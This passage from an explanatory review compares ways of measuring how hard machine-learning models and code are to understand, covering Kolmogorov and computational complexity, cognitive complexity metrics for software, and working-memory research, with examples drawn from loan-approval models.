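Some smooth models therefore have no short explanation that is accurate everywhere. The theorem does not show whether a given lending model is one of them. Rao also shows that the data matter. If a model has 1,000 inputs but real cases lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of stored values grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000.

An explanation of a single decision can be much shorter because it has to be accurate only for similar applicants. In the example with L = 1, one number is enough for everyone within a distance of 0.1. Rao claims that the length grows only logarithmically for larger neighbourhoods too, but the proof leaves out the space needed to store the extra values.

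### Why not use the shortest program as the metric?

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general. Suppose a program could calculate it for any text. A slightly longer program could then go through all possible texts, find the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print it. But that program would be a description of the text far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that reproduces a model is an upper limit on the model's complexity, but in general analysts cannot confirm that no shorter program exists.

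Rao suggests practical substitutes. The substitute is proportional to n log n for a linear model with n features and to T log T for a tree with T nodes. For a network, it depends mainly on the number of weights and their precision. These substitutes again count a model's parts, so the odd-number rule still scores differently as a tree and as a network.

The measure also depends on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so switching languages changes the complexity of any function by at most the length of an interpreter. Rao considers this constant negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but people want simple explanations, for which it can matter. If an interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the choice of language could reverse the order of Models A and B. Someone could even design a language in which a single symbol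 stands for Model C.

A short program can also be hard to follow. A bank could look up the digit of π whose position equals the applicant's income in dollars, and approve the application if that digit is even. The rule fits in one sentence, but a loan officer could work out almost none of its decisions without a computer. Rao says Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function, but gives no evidence from human readers.

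Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, make a more cautious assumption: an explanation must be short for people to understand it, but being short is not enough. They also bring in how well the AI system performs. Leaving out some small terms, their main inequality is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y | x)

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the system answers input x with output y, and C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can work out the system's probabilities, and then needs about −log₂ Q(y | x) more bits to single out y. The explanation and these extra bits together describe how to get y from x, so their combined length cannot be less than C(y | x).

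If the correct outputs are complex and the system gives them high probability, the first term is small and the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people explaining large systems should give up complete faithfulness and cover only the behaviour that matters for the application.

The inequality requires less of an explanation when outputs are short. A program can always print y in full, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. The inequality therefore requires about one bit of explanation for a loan decision, and at most about 500 words for a 500-word chatbot answer. It could require longer explanations for images. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their analysis leaves out running time, and it is running time that makes the rule about π so hard to apply.

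### How hard is it to answer questions about a model?

Computational complexity does take running time into account. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its decisions. They study models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and ask four questions:

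- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision?
- What is the smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are?
- Does a particular set of features guarantee the decision?
- If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval?

Barceló and colleagues compare linear models, multilayer neural networks and free binary decision diagrams. The diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, and no path checks the same feature twice.

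| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a set | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count combinations | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is usually manageable for a computer. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample instead. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution is hard. A #P-complete problem involves counting solutions, and computer scientists believe that such problems are harder still. These comparisons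 assume the standard conjectures that the classes differ.

A points system shows why linear models do well on most of the questions. Suppose five conditions are worth 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 points, the bank approves anyone with at least 7, and an applicant meets all five. The two most valuable conditions give her 8 points, which guarantees approval. No single condition is worth enough to do so. If she lost the most valuable one, she would still have exactly 7 points, so at least two conditions must change to reverse the decision. A computer can find both answers just by sorting the conditions by their points.

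A tree has no such ordering. The conditions on an applicant's path guarantee her decision, but a smaller set of them may be enough, because other leaves can give the same answer. A computer can quickly check any one set by looking at the leaves that remain possible, but with 30 features there are more than a billion sets.

Counting the combinations a tree approves is easy. If Model A's two tests are among five yes-or-no conditions, its approval leaf covers 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations, and the count for a larger tree is the sum over its approval leaves. The points system approves 14 of the 32, but no known method quickly gives an exact count for every linear model with many features and weights of many digits.

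The networks are never easier than the other two classes in this table, which agrees with the common view that they are hardest to explain. But linear models are easier than diagrams for the question about the smallest guaranteeing set, and diagrams are easier for the counting question. A single ranking of all three classes would have to give more weight to one of these questions. Barceló and colleagues accept that their comparison depends on the questions chosen, and leave a more general approach to future research.

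The reversal depends partly on requiring an exact count. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is fast for linear models whose weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast method can approximate the count as closely as required for any weights. So for a bank that accepted a count within 1%, linear models would be at least as manageable as diagrams on all four questions. Under standard assumptions, neither result extends to multilayer networks.

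These results also cannot give an individual model a score. They describe how the worst-case computation grows across a whole class of models. If Model C had five yes-or-no inputs, a laptop could try all 32 combinations and answer every question immediately. Barceló and colleagues did find that, with limits on the precision of the weights and assuming a further conjecture, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. But a developer couldn't use this result to compare two networks of the same depth.

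A person may not be able to use an answer that a computer finds quickly. For a linear model with 1,000 features, software can find the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction almost instantly, but that set might contain 400 features. Barceló and colleagues do not present their definition of interpretability as final, since most other definitions depend on people.

### One decision or every decision

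Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare explanations of one decision with explanations of the whole model. For a single decision, a set of features is sufficient if the applicant's values for those features guarantee the outcome. For the whole model, the set must be sufficient for every possible applicant. Finding the smallest such set has this difficulty:

| Scope | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
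|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Every decision | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The order of diagrams and linear models reverses when the set of features must work for every applicant instead of for a single decision, even though the question is otherwise the same. A set that works for every applicant must contain every feature that can ever affect a decision. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sets, but there is only one minimal set for all applicants, so a computer does not have to search through alternatives.

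For a linear model, the hard part is finding out whether a feature ever matters. In the points system, even a condition worth 1 point decides the outcome for someone who has 6 points without it. All five conditions can matter, so the sufficient set for the whole model has five members, while the set for the applicant with 12 points had only two.

This reversal also depends on the size of the numbers in the model. Bassan and colleagues prove the difficulty for linear models from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. That problem is hard only when the numbers are large. If a bank awards small whole numbers of points, a computer can list every total that the chosen features could produce and check whether any leaves the decision open.

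An auditor might also want to confirm that a protected feature such as gender never affects a decision. Bassan and colleagues show that this check takes polynomial time for diagrams but is coNP-complete for linear models and networks, so diagrams are the easiest of the three to audit in this way.

### Models that vote

Many accurate models are ensembles, which combine the votes of several smaller models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show that explaining an ensemble of trees can be hard even if each tree is tiny. Using fewer trees helps more than using smaller ones. If the number of trees is fixed, a computer can answer in polynomial time four of the five types of question they study. The fifth, finding the smallest guaranteeing set, is hard even for one tree.

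A computer may have to consider every way of choosing one leaf from each tree in an ensemble. Three trees with 100 leaves each have 1,000,000 such combinations, while 100 trees with three leaves each have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Both ensembles have 300 leaves in total, so they are equally complex by leaf count.

By contrast, combining just two linear models is enough to make the questions hard, although most of them are easy to answer for either model alone. Combining neural networks makes no such difference, because an ensemble of networks can be rewritten as one larger network.

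### Guarantees that hold most of the time

A set of features that guarantees a decision in every possible case may be too large to be useful. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) therefore study sets that preserve a decision with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. They look for sets in which removing any feature would lower the probability below that level, although a different set that meets it might be smaller.

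Even for a decision tree, finding such a set for one decision is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. It is hard because learning more about an applicant can make the model's actual decision seem less likely. Low debt might make approval 90% likely, and adding that her accounts are new might reduce this to 60%, even though the model approves her based on all her details.

On average over all applicants, extra information never makes the model's decisions harder to predict. A simple method can therefore explain the whole model. It starts with every feature and keeps removing the one that matters least until any further removal would break the guarantee. On a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that produces its outputs in polynomial time, including a neural network. Trees and networks would both count as easy to explain by this test.

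However, the guarantee covers only the dataset, which can make it almost meaningless. If no two applicants in the data have the same income, each income identifies one applicant and therefore one decision. The method could then return income alone as the explanation, even if the model ignores income.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reviews results on how hard it is to compute counterfactual explanations and semifactual ones, which describe changes that would leave the output the same. The difficulty varies greatly with the model and the type of explanation, and it is still unknown for many combinations of the two.

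*ExplAIner* (2026) presents a query language that lets people ask several kinds of question about models instead of ranking them by one. For suitable classes of models, checking whether a proposed explanation answers a query is manageable. Finding an answer can be much harder. For some queries, even a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly would need to solve more than a polynomial number of them.

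## What is cognitive functional complexity?

Cognitive functional complexity is a score for how hard a computer program is to understand. Unlike computational complexity, it is meant to reflect a human reader's effort. *Measurement of the Cognitive Functional Complexity of Software* (Wang and Shao, 2003) proposed it for ordinary software. It is the second starting point that Li and colleagues suggested for a unified metric.

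*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) reports that professional developers spend, on average, more than half their time understanding code. A score that showed which parts of its software were hard to follow would let a company rewrite them before they caused mistakes. The company can't run an experiment with readers on every new piece of code, so software has to compute the score from the code itself.

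### Earlier measures of code

The oldest measure is the number of lines of code. Auprasert (2009), in *Towards Software Cognitive Complexity Measure with Granular Structures of Unified Factors*, points out that it depends on the programming language and the programmer's skill, and doesn't reflect how difficult the algorithm is. For example, Model A, the two-question decision tree, can be written in one line or seven.

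Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of linearly independent paths through a program. In ordinary code this is the number of decision points plus one, so Model A scores 3. The measure works the same way in any language, but a program without decisions scores 1 regardless of its length.

Cyclomatic complexity also does not account for nesting, where one structure sits inside another. *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023) gives the example of a condition that contains a loop that contains another loop. This code scores 4, the same as if the three structures came one after another, although a reader of the nested version has to keep track of all three at once.

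Maurice Halstead's measures from 1977 count symbols instead of paths. Operators are symbols such as + and <, and operands are the names and numbers they act on. One of his formulas is

difficulty = (different operators / 2) × (total operands / different operands)

Halstead's "difficulty" measure rises when a program uses many kinds of operator or repeats the same operands. His "effort" measure is difficulty multiplied by a measure of the program's length. Auprasert objects that these formulas leave out loops, branches and function calls.

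### Weights for control structures

Wang and Shao's measure combines a program's control structures with the data that pass through it. A control structure determines which instruction the computer carries out next. Each kind has a cognitive weight, and a plain sequence of instructions has a weight of 1. Auprasert lists the weights from 2003:

| Control structure | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
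| Sequence | Carries out instructions in order | 1 |
| If–then–else | Chooses between two branches | 2 |
| Case | Chooses among several branches | 3 |
| For, repeat or while loop | Repeats instructions | 3 |
| Function call | Runs another piece of code | 2 |
| Recursion | Makes a piece of code run itself | 3 |
| Parallel | Runs several pieces of code at once | 4 |
| Interrupt | Breaks off to handle an outside event | 4 |

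*A new measure of software complexity based on cognitive weights*, by Shao and Wang, defines a cognitive weight as the degree of difficulty, or the relative time and effort, of comprehending a piece of software (quoted in Bugayenko's lecture slides, *Cognitive Complexity*). A loop should therefore take about three times as much effort to understand as a plain sequence.

Wang says the weights come from psychological experiments, and he later published revised values. *On Experiments for Measuring Cognitive Weights for Software Control Structures* (Gruhn and Laue, 2007) examines the calibration experiments and discusses how to improve them. Auprasert uses the weights but considers some of them poorly calibrated for more complex processing, such as programs that handle files.

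The complete formula is

complexity = (number of inputs + number of outputs) × total cognitive weight

To find the total weight, an analyst adds the weights of structures that follow one another and multiplies the weights of structures that contain one another. More exactly, she divides the program into blocks that follow one another. Within each block, she adds up the weights at each level of nesting and multiplies the levels together. The total is the sum over all blocks:

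total weight = Σ over blocks [ Π over levels ( Σ of the weights at that level ) ]

In Lavazza and colleagues' example, the total weight is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 when the structures are nested and 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 when they follow one another. Nesting doesn't always raise the total, however. Two conditions weigh 4 either way, because 2 × 2 equals 2 + 2. Three conditions weigh 8 when nested and 6 in sequence.

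Wang and Shao compared the score with the physical size of 20 programs and reported that it was stable across programming languages. This stability is an advantage over counting lines, but it doesn't show that people find high-scoring programs harder to understand.

### Scoring the loan models

Wang and Shao designed the formula for ordinary software, and the scores below are new calculations, not published results. Model A can be written as two nested conditions:

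```
if income >= 30000:
    if debt < 10000:
        approve
    else:
        decline
else:
    decline
```

It has two inputs, one output and a total weight of 2 × 2 = 4, so its score is (2 + 1) × 4 = 12. If a programmer joined the two tests with "and" in a single condition, the total weight would be 2 and the score 6, although the rule is the same.

A measure of reading effort can reasonably depend on how a rule is written. For the odd-number rule with five conditions, a short program can start a count at zero (weight 1), add one for each condition that holds (3 × 2), and then test whether the count is odd (2). With five inputs and one output, it scores 6 × 9 = 54. The equivalent 32-leaf decision tree has five levels of nested conditions, whose weights of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 multiply to 32,768, so it scores 6 × 32,768 = 196,608. Most readers would find the short program much easier, although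 a difference in difficulty this large is hard to believe.

Model C, the small neural network, would normally be written as nested loops:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit in the layer:
        for each input to the unit:
            add weight × input to the unit's total
        add the constant and apply the layer's function
if the final total reaches the cut-off: approve
else: decline
```

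The function in the last layer does not change the total. The three loops have a weight of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the final test adds 2. With five inputs and one output, Model C scores 6 × 29 = 174. This total leaves out the plain statements inside the loops, which would raise the score by the same amount for a network of any size.

The score does not depend on the number of hidden units or on what the network has learned, although it seems reasonable next to Model A's 12. With eight thousand hidden units instead of eight, the loops run for longer but the code stays the same, so the score is still 174. It is also 174 before training, when the weights are random, because the formula does not include the weights, which hold everything the network learns. Only the number of inputs and outputs changes the score, so a network with 1,000 inputs would score 1,001 × 29 = 29,029.

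A programmer could instead write Model C as nine formulas, one for each hidden unit and one for the output, followed by the test. If the nonlinear function counts as ordinary arithmetic, the formulas form a single sequence with a weight of 1, and the complexity is 6 × (1 + 2) = 18. Model B, the linear score, also has a complexity of 18 when the program computes the score on one line and tests it on the next, even though Model B is far easier for a loan officer to understand.

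| Program | Inputs and outputs | Total weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, one condition with "and" | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Model A, nested conditions | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Model B, one formula and a test | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Model C, nine formulas and a test | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Model C, nested loops and a test | 6 | 29 | 174 |

The formula should arguably count the parameters as inputs, since they are also data, and Wang's later version of the measure may allow this. *Experience‑Weighted Cognitive Complexity Metric for Software Understandability* (Idris, Isah and colleagues, 2026) gives that version as operational complexity multiplied by architectural complexity, which covers local data structures as well as inputs and outputs. If each of the 57 parameters counts separately, Model C scores (57 + 6) × 29 = 1,827. A network with 1,000 hidden units has 7,001 parameters and would score 203,203. The measure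 would then respond to size, but mainly because it would be a parameter count multiplied by a constant. It would still give a trained network and a random one the same score.

Cyclomatic complexity has the same problem. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) examines whether the international software quality standards ISO/IEC 25000 suit machine learning. The standards use cyclomatic complexity to measure how easy software is to maintain. Kuwajima and Ishikawa consider it unsuitable for machine-learning components because these have only one independent path, so the score is always the same.

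That is true of a network written out as formulas, but not of all machine learning models. A trained decision tree written as nested conditions has one path for each leaf. But software can also store the tree's conditions in a table and work through them with one short loop. The same loop can run a tree with three leaves or three thousand, so a measure of control flow would give both trees the same score. The score therefore depends on whether the programmer puts the learned rules in the code or in the data.

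Kuwajima and Ishikawa suggest measuring structural complexity by the number of parameters, layers or multiplications, or by numerical precision. They say developers also need a measure of behavioural complexity, meaning robustness, because two networks with the same structure can behave very differently. This is close to the distinction between expressive capacity and effective complexity. Researchers who adapt cognitive measures to machine learning must likewise choose between scoring the code and scoring what the model has learned.

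### Are the weights and the multiplication justified?

Multiplying weights requires knowing how much harder one structure is than another, not just which is harder. Flater (2020), in *Quantities and Units for Software Product Measurements*, distinguishes an ordinal scale, on which only the order of the numbers is meaningful, from a ratio scale such as length, on which 6 is twice as much as 3. If the experiments show only that loops are harder than conditions, the weights are ordinal, and a loop could have a weight of 7 as easily as 3. Three conditions in a row have a total weight of 6, so a loop would be simpler than them with a weight of 3 but more complex with a weight of 7.

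Nesting magnifies such errors. If the true weight of a loop were 4 instead of 3, the combined weight of Model C's three nested loops would be 64 instead of 27, and the score would rise from 174 to 396. Flater's catalogue of software metrics for NIST, the American standards institute, excludes metrics that depend on made-up numbers such as arbitrary weighting factors. Wang and Shao's measure therefore depends heavily on the quality of the calibration experiments.

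Researchers have also disagreed about how to combine data with control structures. Auprasert describes several attempts, including two by Sanjay Misra. In 2006 Misra replaced the number of inputs and outputs with the number of times operators and operands occur. In 2007 he argued that nothing justified multiplying by the total weight of the control structures, and proposed adding the occurrences of input and output variables to that weight instead. Auprasert finds multiplication acceptable for inputs, because they pass through the program's whole structure, but not for symbols that appear in only one part of it.

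Choosing to add rather than multiply can reverse a ranking even when the counts stay the same. A program with no branches and a total of ten inputs and outputs scores 10 by multiplication, below Model A's 12. By addition it scores 11, above Model A's 7.

Multiplication also inflates the score when unrelated pieces of code are combined. Suppose a bank has two rules like Model A, one for car loans and one for mortgages, that use separate inputs. Each scores 12. A program that runs one after the other has six inputs and outputs and a total weight of 8, so it scores 48. That is four times the score of either rule, although a reader who can take the rules one at a time has only twice as much to understand.

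### Weyuker's properties

In the 1980s the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed nine properties for judging measures of program complexity, and researchers still use them to test new ones:

1. Some programs have different scores.
2. Only finitely many programs have any given score.
3. Some different programs have the same score.
4. Some programs that do the same thing have different scores.
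5. Adding code to a program never lowers its score.
6. Adding the same code to two programs with equal scores can make their scores differ.
7. Changing the order of a program's statements can change its score.
8. Renaming things does not change the score.
9. Some combined programs score more than the sum of their parts.

Auprasert reports that Wang and Shao's measure has every property except the sixth, which is that adding the same code to two equally complex programs can make them differ in complexity. This property matters because the added code might interact with one program and not the other. Total weight does lack it, since the weights of two programs are added together when one follows the other.

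The full formula appears to have it, though. Model A has three inputs and outputs in total and a weight of 4, and another program might have six and a weight of 2, so both score 12. Adding a separate loop with one input, one output and a weight of 3 gives 5 × 7 = 35 for the first and 8 × 5 = 40 for the second. The scores differ only because the first factor changed, so this doesn't show that the formula detects interactions.

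The second property looks more doubtful. If a run of formulas of any length counts as one sequence, Model C written out with eight or more hidden units always scores 18, so infinitely many programs would share that score.

These properties are weak evidence about human understanding. None of them involves a reader, and the eighth requires a measure to ignore variable names, which matter to readers. Model A would be harder to follow if its variables were called q7 and z2 instead of income and debt, but both versions would have to get the same score.

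### Do such scores predict how well people understand code?

Direct tests with readers are more informative, but few concern Wang and Shao's formula itself. Bugayenko describes a 2006 test of a variant by Dharmender Singh Kushwaha and Arun Kumar Misra. They gave 25 students 15 programs each, asked them to work out what problem each program addressed, and timed them. Programs with higher scores took longer. This supports the variant, but longer programs tend to contain more of everything that such measures count, so a line count might have predicted the times too.

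There is better evidence for Cognitive Complexity, a separate measure with a confusingly similar name. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, introduced it in 2017. It has no experimentally calibrated weights and adds 1 for each loop, condition or other break in the linear flow of the code, plus 1 for each level of nesting around it. The nested example from Lavazza and colleagues scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the same structures placed one after another score 3. The three loops in Model C would also score 6, whatever the size of the network.

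Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested this measure on data from ten earlier experiments, which together contained 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. They averaged the participants' results for each piece of code, correlated these averages with the scores, and combined the correlations across experiments. If the measure works, participants should take longer on high-scoring code, give fewer correct answers and rate it as harder to understand.

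| Outcome | Experiments | Pieces of code | Combined correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of ease | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

The correlation with time is fairly strong for a score that software can compute. In an earlier experiment on 121 measures, which Muñoz Barón and colleagues cite, only one had even a weak correlation with time (0.11). But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in average times. Averaging over participants also removes the differences between readers, so the score would predict any one person's time less well.

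The weak result for correct answers matters more for explainability, because simulatability tests score people on correct predictions. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that participants made up for harder code by spending longer on it. If so, the measure may reflect how much effort it takes to understand the code more than whether people understand it. The result could differ for loan officers who have only a minute per application.

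Most of the code was also simple. In nine of the ten experiments the median score was 4 or less, and only one experiment included code that scored above 16. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about very complex programs.

Lavazza and colleagues used more realistic tasks but far fewer people. Three master's students found and fixed faults in 32 pieces of code from two open-source Java projects. They had no time limit and eventually solved every task, so the researchers measured understanding by the time each student took. Statistical models based on one or two code measures predicted these times with an average error of about 30%. SonarSource's measure offered no substantial improvement over older ones. Three participants are too few to support strong conclusions about programmers in general, but Lavazza and colleagues reasonably conclude that future work should account for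 who is reading the code.

Brain recordings offer a way to measure effort without relying on time or ratings. Hao, Hijazi and colleagues (2026), in *Complementarity in software code complexity metrics*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, while 35 programmers of varying expertise read programs of varying complexity. They then calculated how closely each code measure followed the mental effort that the recordings indicated:

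| Measure | Spearman correlation with mental effort |
|---|---|
| Halstead's effort | 0.66 |
| Halstead's difficulty | 0.64 |
| SonarSource's Cognitive Complexity | 0.35 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.33 |

Halstead's measures, which ignore control structures, did almost twice as well as the two that count them. This casts some doubt on the idea behind Wang and Shao's weights, although Hao and colleagues did not report a result for the formula that uses them. The finding also suggests that much of the effort of reading code goes into keeping track of names, numbers and operations.

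No single measure fully captured the complexity that the programmers experienced, so Hao and colleagues combined several in regression models, the best of which reached an R² of 0.87. Code measures together may thus contain much more information about effort than any one of them does. However, 0.87 was the highest value among several models, and a flexible model can fit one set of programs and readers closely without predicting others as well. Combining the measures into a single number also depended on the recordings, so the combination would need new tests before anyone used it for a different audience or task.

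Mental effort also differs from understanding, since a reader who gives up may show little effort while one who concentrates hard may understand everything. Bugayenko quotes an earlier EEG study that found signs of mental effort levelling off as code became more complex. Past that point, researchers might not be able to use EEG recordings to tell a difficult program from an almost impossible one.

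## How have cognitive measures been applied to machine-learning models?

Wang and Shao's formula scores a program's code, so it gives a trained network and a random one the same result. Other researchers have tried to score machine-learning models or their explanations more directly, using what psychologists know about memory and learning. Most of these scores depend on the idea that people can keep only a few things in mind at once.

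### Working memory and chunks

Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. Rudin's argument for sparse models relies on the common estimate that it holds seven items, plus or minus two, which comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Cowan's *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015) describes the three kinds of experiment behind the estimate. People could sort tones or lines into only five to nine categories, repeat lists of about seven words or digits, and supposedly see at a glance how many objects were in a group of up to about seven. Miller suspected that the match between the three numbers was a coincidence.

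Cowan thinks the idea of a chunk may have been Miller's most important contribution. Miller proposed that memory is limited to a number of familiar units, or chunks. The limit cannot be a fixed amount of information, measured in bits, because people can repeat about as many words as digits, although there are thousands of possible words and only ten digits. The letters FBICIAUSA are three chunks to someone who recognises FBI, CIA and USA, but could be nine to someone who doesn't.

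Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller's seven was only a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks. Miller did not object. He told Cowan that the economist Herbert Simon used to say, "George had the right idea, but the wrong number." Miller also suggested that people can repeat seven digits because they rehearse the first few and still have an echo of the last few. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, cite experiments in which people who were prevented from rehearsing recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together.

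Psychologists still disagree about how working memory is limited. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2024) contrasts two theories. In one, memory has about four slots, and people forget whatever does not fit. In the other, people can store any number of items, but each extra item makes their memory of the rest less precise. The first theory would justify a maximum length for explanations, but the second would not, because understanding would decline gradually as explanations got longer.

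Chunks are also hard to count. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, imagines someone who hears "The man ordered a scone and waited for his coffee" and recalls "The man ordered a scone waited coffee". One standard method counts one chunk because all the words come from the same sentence, while another counts three because the gaps mark boundaries between chunks. Even a familiar group of words may not behave as a single unit. Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019), in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, found signs that people compress three-word chunks in short-term memory but use long-term knowledge to fill in partly forgotten words in two-word chunks.

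Most of these experiments test memory for material that is no longer in view. A loan officer can usually keep an explanation in front of her, so a list of ten reasons isn't necessarily too long. The memory limit matters more when she has to combine several facts at once.

### Cognitive load

Cognitive load theory, which psychologists developed to improve teaching, deals with this need to combine facts. It distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the material, from extraneous load, which comes from poor presentation. Intrinsic load rises with the number of elements a person has to consider together. Model B, the linear score, has five weights, but a reader can consider them one at a time. In Model C, the small neural network, the effect of debt depends on the other four inputs, so the reader has to consider all five together. People may be able to handle as few as two or three new interacting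 elements, according to *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability* (2024).

Cognitive load also depends on what the reader already knows. People store knowledge in long-term memory as schemas, which are organised patterns they can treat as one item. Someone who has learned to calculate a weighted sum can think of it as one operation, while a beginner has to think about multiplying and adding. A detail that helps a beginner can therefore be redundant for an expert.

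The 2024 analysis applies the theory to a model for detecting signs of depression in the way people walk. The model has only three layers and uses familiar features such as walking speed and head posture. Even so, a diagram of just one component was hard to read in full, and enlarging it forced readers to divide their attention between partial views. A model with a simple structure can therefore impose a high load. However, the analysis does not turn load into a score.

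### Counting the chunks in an explanation

Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, propose a score based on chunks:

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

Here Nᵢ is the number of chunks that go into the model, Nₒ is the number in the explanation, and I is the strength of the interaction between them, from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1 and are equal unless the analyst has a reason to change them. A higher score is better, and the maximum of 1 requires one input chunk, one output chunk and no interaction.

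They tested the formula on models that predict mortgage bankruptcy. One version used 30 original features. A second used seven, which matched the "five Cs" that lenders traditionally consider: character, capacity, capital, collateral and cycle. A third combined those seven into five new features, one for each C.

| Features | Input chunks | Output chunks | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
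| Original | 30 | 30 | 0.556 | 0.170 |
| Selected | 7 | 7 | 0.523 | 0.254 |
| Five Cs | 7 | 5 | 0.525 | 0.272 |

The five Cs scored 60% higher than the original features, and Islam and colleagues report that predictive performance hardly suffered. But they left testing the explanations with people to future work, so the experiment shows only that the formula gives shorter lists higher scores.

The scores also depend on what counts as a chunk. Islam and colleagues count features, although each of the five Cs is a weighted sum of other features. An experienced lender may think of "capacity" as one idea, but an applicant would probably have to ask what went into it. If she needs to know about all seven underlying features, the output has seven chunks and the score falls to 0.254, the same as for the second version. A bank could also combine everything into one number called "creditworthiness".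 With the same inputs and interaction, the score would rise to 0.539, although the applicant would learn almost nothing. The formula has no term for faithfulness or for how much an explanation leaves out.

The chunk terms don't reflect a memory limit either. Going from two input chunks to three lowers the first term by 0.167 before weighting, while going from seven to thirty lowers it by only 0.110. If people can hold about four chunks in memory, the second change should matter more.

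The interaction term can also outweigh large differences in length. With equal weights, Model B scores 0.467 because it has five inputs, five reasons and no interaction. A linear score over 1,000 features, all listed in the explanation, would still get 0.334. That is better than any of the mortgage models, including the one whose explanation uses five features. Islam and colleagues sometimes describe interaction as correlation between features, but the two are different. Income and debt can be strongly correlated among applicants even though Model B adds their effects.

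### The effort of learning an algorithm

*Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (Lalor and Guo, 2022) takes a different approach, scoring how hard an algorithm would be for a particular group of people to learn. Lalor and Guo define interpretability as how well a particular person can understand an algorithm, which is close to explainability as defined here.

The method needs the algorithm and a list of the operations that the group already knows. The first step is to draw the algorithm as a control flow graph, a diagram of the order in which a computer carries out its instructions. The next is to replace any part of the diagram that the group knows as a single operation with one node. Each remaining node n then has a cognitive load of

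CL(n) = C(n) + P(n) + 1

where C(n) is the number of conditions that a reader has to keep in mind and P(n) is the number of earlier operations whose results feed directly into the node. The 1 stands for the operation itself. The total score for algorithm a and user group u is

CC(a, u) = Σ e^CL(n)

where e is about 2.718. A higher score means that the algorithm is harder to understand. Lalor and Guo use an exponential because they expect load to rise faster than the number of interacting elements.

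Their first example calculates a shop's revenue from prices and quantities. A beginner multiplies each price by its quantity, which has a load of 1, and adds the results, which has a load of 2 because addition depends on multiplication. The score is e + e², or about 10.1. Someone who knows this calculation as a dot product considers one operation, so the score is e, or about 2.7. If the shop counts only items that cost more than $10, both people have to keep one condition in mind throughout, and the scores rise to 27.5 and 7.4. Each further condition of this kind multiplies the score by e. A loop over the whole list adds nothing, because people understand "all items" without imagining every repetition.

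The second example compares two methods of predicting how a user will rate an item such as a film. The simpler one starts with the average rating and adjusts it for the item and the user. The other, called nearest neighbours, averages the ratings of users with similar tastes.

| Method | Score, less mathematics | Score, more mathematics | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with adjustments | 172 | 172 | 0.872 |
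| Nearest neighbours | 360 | 259 | 0.791 |

The scores support the common view that the first method is easier to understand, but a much cruder measure, the number of operations, gives the same order. The first method has 6 operations, and nearest neighbours has 12 or 17, depending on the reader's knowledge.

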